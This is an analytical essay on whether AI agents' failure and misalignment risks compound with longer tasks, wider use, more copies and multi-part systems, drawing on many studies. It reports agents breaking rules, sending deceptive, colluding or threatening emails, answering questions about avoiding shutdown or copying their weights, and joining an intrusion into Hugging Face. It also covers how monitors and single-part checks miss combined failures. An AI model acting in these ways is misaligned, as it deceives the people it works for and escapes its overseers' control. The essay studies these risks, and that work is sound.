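Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard stayed constant, it would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, but the true figures are 38% and 25%. The apparent hazard falls from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the ninth because nearly all of the eight-hour successes are on easy tasks. The 24 alignment requirements in the good and bad worlds behaved the same way, with each success making the next more likely.

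Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao made it precise. For any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, there is a mixture of constant hazards that produces exactly that curve. Mixtures of rising hazards can produce it too. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied widely between tasks, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models. Those estimates therefore can't show that the hazard falls within a task. The human figure has the further problem of pooling people of different abilities.

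Repeating each task helps show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. Both short runs should therefore succeed as often as the long run, which is 55% of the time in the example above. If the hazard falls during a task, the long run should do better than the pair, because its second hour is safer than its first. If the hazard rises, the pair should do better.

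Zhao applied this comparison to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. Among models with horizons above 100 minutes, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer one. But when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with human testers, this result held for none of the ten models in the newer release.

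The comparison also assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. The 24-step chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b, though they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's input.

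Per-step reliability (p) can fall as the number of steps (N) grows, so an engineer who measures an agent's accuracy on short tasks and raises it to a higher power to predict accuracy on longer ones may be too optimistic. METR's data record only whether an agent finished, which generally isn't enough to tell whether steps in longer tasks are less reliable from the start or become less reliable during the run.

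Zhao's chains provide separate evidence of a rising hazard, since every step could be checked. If the hazard were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was on average 50 percentage points lower than that square, so the hazard rose in the second half for at least some of the problems.

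### Human minutes and agent steps

Part of the confusion comes from using human time for N. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

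The effect of task length also depends on the type of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. With credit for partial completion, the models' score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

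Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than pᴺ predicts, but their overall results don't support this:

| Human time | Tasks completed, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Their calculation assumes that tasks in the second group have twice as many steps as those in the first, and tasks in the third group four times as many. The product rule then predicts completion rates of 58% and 34%, so the models did slightly better than predicted in one group and much better in the other. The claim of faster decay relies on two models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 22% of the tasks in the third group, against a prediction of 33%. But it completed 34% of the longest tasks, against a prediction of 11% if the number of steps doubled again.

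Khanal and colleagues explain the supposed excess by positively correlated errors, since an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it. But if a task fails at the first error and each step's error rate stays the same, positive correlation makes success more likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Persistence lowers the success rate if the agent could have recovered from a first error but sticking to it makes a fatal one more likely, or if it raises the average error rate of later steps. In their data, GLM-4.5 Air also failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They attribute this to persistent errors, but longer tasks could equally be harder from the start, as in Zhao's chains.

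In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) counted steps directly in 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In one, the agent had to track account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. For 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, pᴺ fit the decline in performance better than a straight line or a sudden drop did.

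Success seems to drop more suddenly on the node task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with 2 or 4 steps, 87% with 8 steps and 13% with 16. If the chance of failure at each step were constant, 87% at 8 steps would imply 76% at 16. The observed percentages appear to come from 15 runs at each length, so they are imprecise, but chance can hardly explain the gap between 76% and 13%.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. This doesn't by itself show that the hazard rate, the chance of an error at the next step in runs that have not yet gone wrong, rises as a run continues. If one mistake makes all later steps wrong, a constant 5% hazard rate will lower the share of runs still correct from 95% at the first step to 44% at the sixteenth.

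The models were also small or old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, so their accuracy is weak evidence about leading agents at the end of 2026. Mittal calls collapse on sufficiently long tasks a mathematical certainty. That is true for any fixed p below 1 if errors are permanent, but the collapse could come at 16 steps or 16 million. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict agents' reliability on them.

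### Small gains, much longer tasks

Compounding also works in the developer's favour. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged pᴺ to give the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

If the required success rate is 50%, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can handle tasks of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can handle about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

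To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one or more words per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. However, addition is an unusually forgiving test because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them separately.

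The time horizons METR measures have also grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, about twelve times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. On the constant-hazard model, the chance of failing per minute of human working time had fallen by the same factor. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in METR's test suite.

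Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for these errors changed the estimated doubling time of horizons by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR published a new assessment in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Long time horizons on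 automatically checked tasks may therefore overstate how far agents can get without such checks, particularly if agents rely on the checks to find their mistakes.

### What happens after a mistake

Uncorrected errors can make the hazard rise as an agent takes more steps. Suppose an agent makes a minor slip at 5% of steps, and a slip raises the chance of a fatal mistake at every later step from 1% to 10%. The hazard of a fatal mistake starts at 1%, reaches 3.7% after ten steps, when 30% of the surviving runs contain a slip, and eventually levels off at about 6%. If the agent has a 50% chance of repairing an existing slip at each step, the hazard stays below 2%.

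This effect can mask the one from mixed difficulty, because slips raise the hazard over time while the early failure of hard tasks lowers it. The two can roughly cancel, so a success curve that follows pᴺ doesn't show that the steps are independent.

Sinha and colleagues showed that a model's own mistakes can make it more likely to make further ones. They scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so an old error didn't count again, and accuracy still fell over a run. They then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

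Changing what the agent remembers gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason first. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the record made performance decline faster, perhaps because the agents lost their own intermediate work. When Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for long tasks, six of the ten models did worse and none improved. Restarting from a checked result worked better. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, the error rate returned to about that of a short chain.

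Agents often have the information they need to find a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

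The agents or their tools flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, and then went wrong again in another way. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

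These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. Agents that find and fix their mistakes usually succeed, so most of their runs are excluded. An AI model also did the annotation, and its agreement with human annotators wasn't measured. The study is more useful for explaining why recovery fails. Agents often had the evidence they needed but didn't use it well.

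Recovery is also where task errors are the poorest guide to alignment failures. An agent trying to get the right answer has a reason to correct its mistakes, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal may find nothing to correct, because the run is going well by that goal's standard. A high rate of recovery from coding mistakes would therefore be weak evidence that misaligned behaviour corrects itself over a long run.

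## Do longer runs, harder tasks and wider use make misaligned behaviour more likely?

Use of an AI model grows when people give it longer and harder tasks, when more people use it, or when more copies run at once. Risk compounds with this growth only if each new step, conversation or copy is a fresh chance of failure. For example, a model that misbehaves at random in one run out of a thousand will almost certainly misbehave at least once in a hundred thousand runs. If misbehaviour instead comes from a settled disposition, the model misbehaves every time a certain situation arises, and running a model without that disposition more often will not make it misbehave.

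### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic. They gave a model the same question or task about 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the intended one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as its mistakes become less consistent.

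They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. Only the safety questions concern alignment. On all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern could then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

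Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with those of smaller models, their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but equally or more random on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

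Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for bad goals that developers reward by mistake during training, which would show up as bias.

However, incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while systematic errors also become more common. This happened on the science questions, where systematic error and variance both grew with reasoning length, and variance grew faster.

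Incoherence is also a poor guide to rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in a share p of its runs at a task and badly in the rest. With the squared error that Hägele and colleagues use for software repairs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. A model that sabotages its task in 1% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 99%, even if it pursues the same hidden goal in all of those runs.

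A critic in the debate over RobertM's *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* asked why it should be reassuring that a model's variance is far larger than its bias. A member of the research team replied that such a model's bad goals would be less consistent across instances and over time. The 1% example shows that a high ratio of variance to bias does not imply this. The team also conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and one member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

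### Goals and rules over a long run

Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, is closer to what people fear from long runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents had to maximise profit for a set number of quarters and then switch to their main goal of cutting emissions. All four drifted more when they had spent longer maximising profit, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64.

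Text length alone did not explain the drift. When the team replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

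*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed essentially no drift under 30 steps of pressure to abandon their goal. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The content of the history therefore mattered more than the number of steps. Some of the apparent drift was also due to a misunderstanding of the task. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently once it was told to reinvest its existing holdings too.

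Agents can also keep their goal but break a rule about how to pursue it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave agents rules such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asked the agent to resume the task, with or without repeating the rule. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule.

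| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |

For GPT-5.5, a long history did not change the rate on its own, and neither did failing to repeat the rule, but together they raised it twelvefold. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted no increase.

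Shen and colleagues also prove a condition under which an agent that runs forever will eventually break a rule with probability 1. Let εₖ be a lower limit on the chance that the agent breaks the rule at its k-th opportunity, whatever its history of safe behaviour. The condition is that the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … grows without limit. The proof does not assume that the opportunities are independent. If the lower limit is 1% at every opportunity, the chance of a violation within 100 opportunities is at least 63%.

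An agent whose hazard is always above zero may still never break the rule. If the hazard falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of this is 50%. The condition also fails if some agents reliably check the rule, because their hazard is zero. The experiment measured violations when an agent resumed a task once, so it doesn't show whether the hazard stays high over hundreds of opportunities.

Correct decisions early in a run can make an agent more likely to break a rule later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 small models that decide whether to carry out requests involving a user's data. In one task, the seventh of ten requests was to delete a file under a legal hold. In half of the runs, an earlier request concerned a similar file whose hold had ended, so deleting it was correct. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning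 then broke the rule in 53% of runs, compared with 5.5% when the earlier file was an ordinary one. All 13 models broke the rule more often after the similar file, although one rose only from zero to four violations in 1,536 runs.

One correct precedent was enough to produce this effect, and three more added little. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared. Most models that had to give a verdict before acting judged the forbidden request to be allowed. These violations therefore look more like mistakes with serious consequences than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

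*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) records conduct that is harder to explain as an oversight. Agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with instructions that neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The team classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high after the sender had received a misaligned email. Longer runs may therefore increase the risk by exposing agents to more situations that provoke misconduct, rather than through the number of steps itself.

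Comparisons between long and short runs can also confuse cause and effect. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) found that agents took two to three times as many steps when they ran into errors, and that runs with harmful behaviour were longer still. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. These runs may therefore have been long because of the errors and harmful behaviour, not the other way round.

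### A billion conversations

The case for compounding is simpler for wider use. If a model misbehaves with probability q in each of N independent conversations, the chance of at least one incident follows the formula for a series system:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a billion users each have one conversation a day, the results are as follows.

| Chance of misbehaviour per conversation | Expected incidents per day | At least one in a day | At least one in a year |
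|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.4% |

When a single case would be a disaster, the column that matters is the chance of at least one case. For lesser harms, the expected number of cases, qN, is more useful. It grows in proportion to use and is correct even if the conversations are not independent.

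Testing cannot easily rule out such low rates. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a billion conversations, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without an incident.

If the same source of risk comes up repeatedly, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of an incident. Tian and colleagues derive this for a request that someone resends after a refusal. Suppose an agent wrongly grants 5% of requests on average. If every item carries the same 5% risk, ten requests for one item have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If half of the items carry a 10% risk and the other half none, the chance is 33%. If the agent always releases 5% of the items and never releases the rest, the chance stays at 5%.

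The vending-machine emails show a similar gap. Agents sent about 33 emails on average. If each email had an independent 12.6% chance of being misaligned, about 99% of agents that sent that many would have sent at least one misaligned email. The actual share was 75%. Some agents may have sent fewer emails than average, and others may have been more honest than average.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

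To use the formula, a developer needs an estimate of q for behaviour that may never have appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to get one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used the model's output probabilities or repeated sampling to estimate the probability p that each query would produce the behaviour, rather than recording whether it did. The chance of at least one incident then depends on each query's own p instead of a single q, and much of it often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. They therefore forecast the highest probability among a larger number of queries. To do this, they convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small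 test and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the chance is about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of a thousand queries would probably not have revealed the behaviour.

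To test the method on misaligned behaviour, the team generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. In the harder cases, where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error was 0.14. Forecasts of how many prompts would make that answer more likely than not were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

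This is good evidence that small tests contain information about rare behaviour, but the forecasts covered increases of up to a thousandfold, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does when it can act. The method also assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the forecasts would be too low.

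### Why copies are not separate trials

Copies of a model share the same parameters and therefore the same dispositions. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is disposed to deceive its users whenever it can, and they run 100 copies. Either all the copies have this disposition or none do, so the risk is very different from that of 100 copies that each have an independent 10% chance of a random slip.

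| 100 copies | Independent slips | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that misbehave | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one misbehaves | 99.997% | 10% |
| Chance that all misbehave | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |

Multiplying over copies in the second case would greatly overstate the chance that at least one copy misbehaves and understate the chance that they all misbehave at once. The 10% is a measure of the developers' uncertainty about one model, and running more copies does not give that model another chance to turn out badly.

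Many dispositions would show themselves only under certain conditions. If r is the probability that the model has such a disposition, and t is the chance that any given use triggers it, the chance of at least one incident in N uses is

P = r × [1 − (1 − t)ᴺ]

again assuming that the triggers occur independently. With r at 10% and t at one in a million, the chance is 0.01% after a thousand uses, 6.3% after a million and practically 10% after a billion. More use makes it more likely that an existing disposition will show itself, but the risk can never exceed r. If the triggers are not independent, for example because a news event reaches every copy on the same day, many copies could misbehave together.

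Hägele and colleagues found the same difference when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Combining copies of a model can cancel random errors, but not an error that all the copies share.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an evolutionary example in which all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment has an 80% chance of rewarding the task and a 20% chance of rewarding the rule, and copies that make the wrong choice die out. If every copy always chooses the task, the risk compounds over generations, and the group has only an 11% chance of surviving ten of them. The number of copies doesn't change this risk, because they all make the same choice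 in the same environment and so die out together.

Real agents do not always act in unison. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators also found that some agents refused or held back. But the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their choices were not independent.

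Wider use gives the strongest support to the idea that risks compound, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of uses, both for random slips and for rare triggers of a disposition that a model already has. The main uncertainty is the rate of serious misaligned behaviour, which nobody has measured at the scale of a billion users. The evidence on longer and harder tasks is weaker. Current models do break more rules when their histories are long, but mostly because they overlook the rules, and no experiment has shown that the risk of misaligned goals grows steadily with each step. Running more copies of one model does not compound the risk of a bad disposition, but adding different models could. If ten separately trained models each had an independent 10% chance of a dangerous disposition, the chance that at least one had it would be 65%, though similar training methods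 could make the models fail in the same ways.

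## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe system?

The calculation for ten separately trained models counts only dangers that lie within a single model. A product made of several models, tools and programs can also suffer interaction failures, in which every part works but the combination fails. A reliability block diagram has no box for these, because it assigns every failure to a part. Adding the factor that the product rule lacks gives

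P(system is safe) = P(all parts work) × P(no interaction failure, given that all parts work)

The second factor is at most 1, so leaving it out can only make the system look safer than it is.

### Counting the combinations

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 subsets containing at least two parts.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
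| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Suppose that each part has a 0.1% chance of failing, each pair of parts has a 0.01% chance of interacting dangerously, and these events are independent. A system of ten parts then fails 1.4% of the time, mostly because a part has failed. A system of a hundred parts fails 45% of the time, mostly because of interactions, whereas the product rule applied to the parts alone would give 9.5%. Under that rule, each new part adds less risk than the last. With interactions, risk can accelerate as the system grows, because the eleventh part adds ten new pairs and the hundredth adds 99.

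However, the number of pairs is only the number of places where a harmful interaction could occur. If each of the hundred parts exchanges data with four others, there are 200 connected pairs instead of 4,950, and the risk from interactions falls from 39% to 2%.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A reliable part consistently does what its specification requires, but that may be the wrong thing to do in the system around it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that accidents can result from working components that interact in unsafe ways.

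The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after engine ignition on its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance unit ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and a number derived from that speed became too large for the 16 bits the software allowed for it. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart. No hardware had failed, so more reliable hardware would not have helped.

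### Must complex systems have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents of this general kind are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that nobody can foresee or prevent them. He developed this theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. As Dulac and colleagues define the terms, parts of an interactively complex system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others, which leaves little time to respond.

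He added that safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts and interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in Michigan's Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The main reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed complex and tightly coupled but had long records of safe operation. They attributed this safety to habits such as attending to small problems, learning from mistakes and letting the most expert people make decisions in a crisis.

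*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both theories named in its title. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart of complexity and coupling but has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory partly circular.

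The reply has a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with few points of contact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Air traffic control's record therefore shows that designers can limit interactions, usually by giving up some efficiency, but not that a well-run organisation can safely run a tightly coupled system. The developer of an AI product could likewise restrict which agents exchange messages and which tools they share.

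### Two proofs about AI agents

In 2026 two papers turned the engineers' observation into theorems about AI agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities combine to produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that an agent starting with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

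The smallest counterexample to part-by-part safety has three capabilities and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f, where f is forbidden

Let u₁ be the ability to read customer records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the company, and f the ability to leak the records. The rule that produces f requires both u₁ and u₂. An agent with only u₁ cannot apply it, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. If the two agents work together, they have both abilities, so cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

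The failure depends on the rule needing both inputs. If every rule needed only one, any forbidden capability the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that had it could have reached the forbidden one alone. Checking every pair would still miss a rule that needs three inputs. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can add up to a harmful one.

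The theorem is compatible with checking the whole system. Spera gives a fast algorithm for computing the closure, so testing a particular team is easy once someone knows all the rules and has written them down, though knowing them is the harder task in practice. The same algorithm can also decide whether a set is minimally unsafe, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe, although Spera claims that this is intractable in general. It takes one run on the whole set and one more with each capability removed.

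The model also leaves out safeguards, because an added capability can only expand what agents can reach, never block it. It describes what agents could do together, but an alignment failure also depends on what they are disposed to do.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops, and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. Otherwise, the receivers stop. All four agents are safe alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, but not with receiver 1.

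Therefore, no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Suppose two agents were safe together exactly when both were on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are unsafe together, which contradicts the assumption.

This result depends in large part on the word "exactly". A stricter list could leave out both receivers and still guarantee safety, but it would also reject some harmless pairs. In this proof, "safe alone" means safe without messages from anyone else, so an examiner could also detect the receivers by trying every message they might get. Franco and Gershenson show that even this wouldn't always be enough, because two agents can run different programs whose combined effect is a dangerous program. Neither agent runs the dangerous program itself, so a monitor that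 watched only one of them would see nothing forbidden.

They also construct teams in which each agent is simple enough to check completely in a fixed time, but checking the team is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No efficient method for such problems is known.

Both papers show that a system can be unsafe even when each part has been approved on its own. Neither measures how often safe parts form an unsafe system, because the proof needs only one counterexample and the examples were designed to fail.

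### How often safe parts combine badly

The available measurements cover risky permissions, broken rules and ordinary task errors. None of them tests whether agents with acceptable goals can form a team that pursues a bad goal.

The theorem needs a step that requires two or more capabilities at once. Spera found such steps in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools. An automatic rule identified many of them, and an independent test of its accuracy was still pending. Most such steps are harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a customer's profile and a list of flights to find the best price. The figure shows that the theorem's conditions are common, and Spera does not present it as a rate of safety failures.

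Two studies come closer by searching for dangerous combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 1,520 skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. It checked all 211,575 pairs of the 651 skills that passed inspection individually, looking for risky combinations of abilities. About 46% of all the skills could read files and 71% could send data over a network, so it is easy to combine skills that together could leak a file. But the method only compares lists of abilities and doesn't test whether an agent would ever misuse them.

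*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of the protocols that agents use to call tools and communicate with each other. It found violations of 30 out of 43 security requirements. In one common arrangement, a tool's output passes to an agent that directs other agents, and the output gains authority as a result. Checking either protocol alone misses this. The requirements all concerned the boundaries between protocols, where violations are most likely, so the 30 out of 43 figure doesn't estimate how many real systems fail.

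The best evidence on how often this happens comes from actual runs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose surrounding software updates itself from experience. In its introductory example, members of an authorised group may use any bank account whose details the agent has. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores an account's details in the agent's memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

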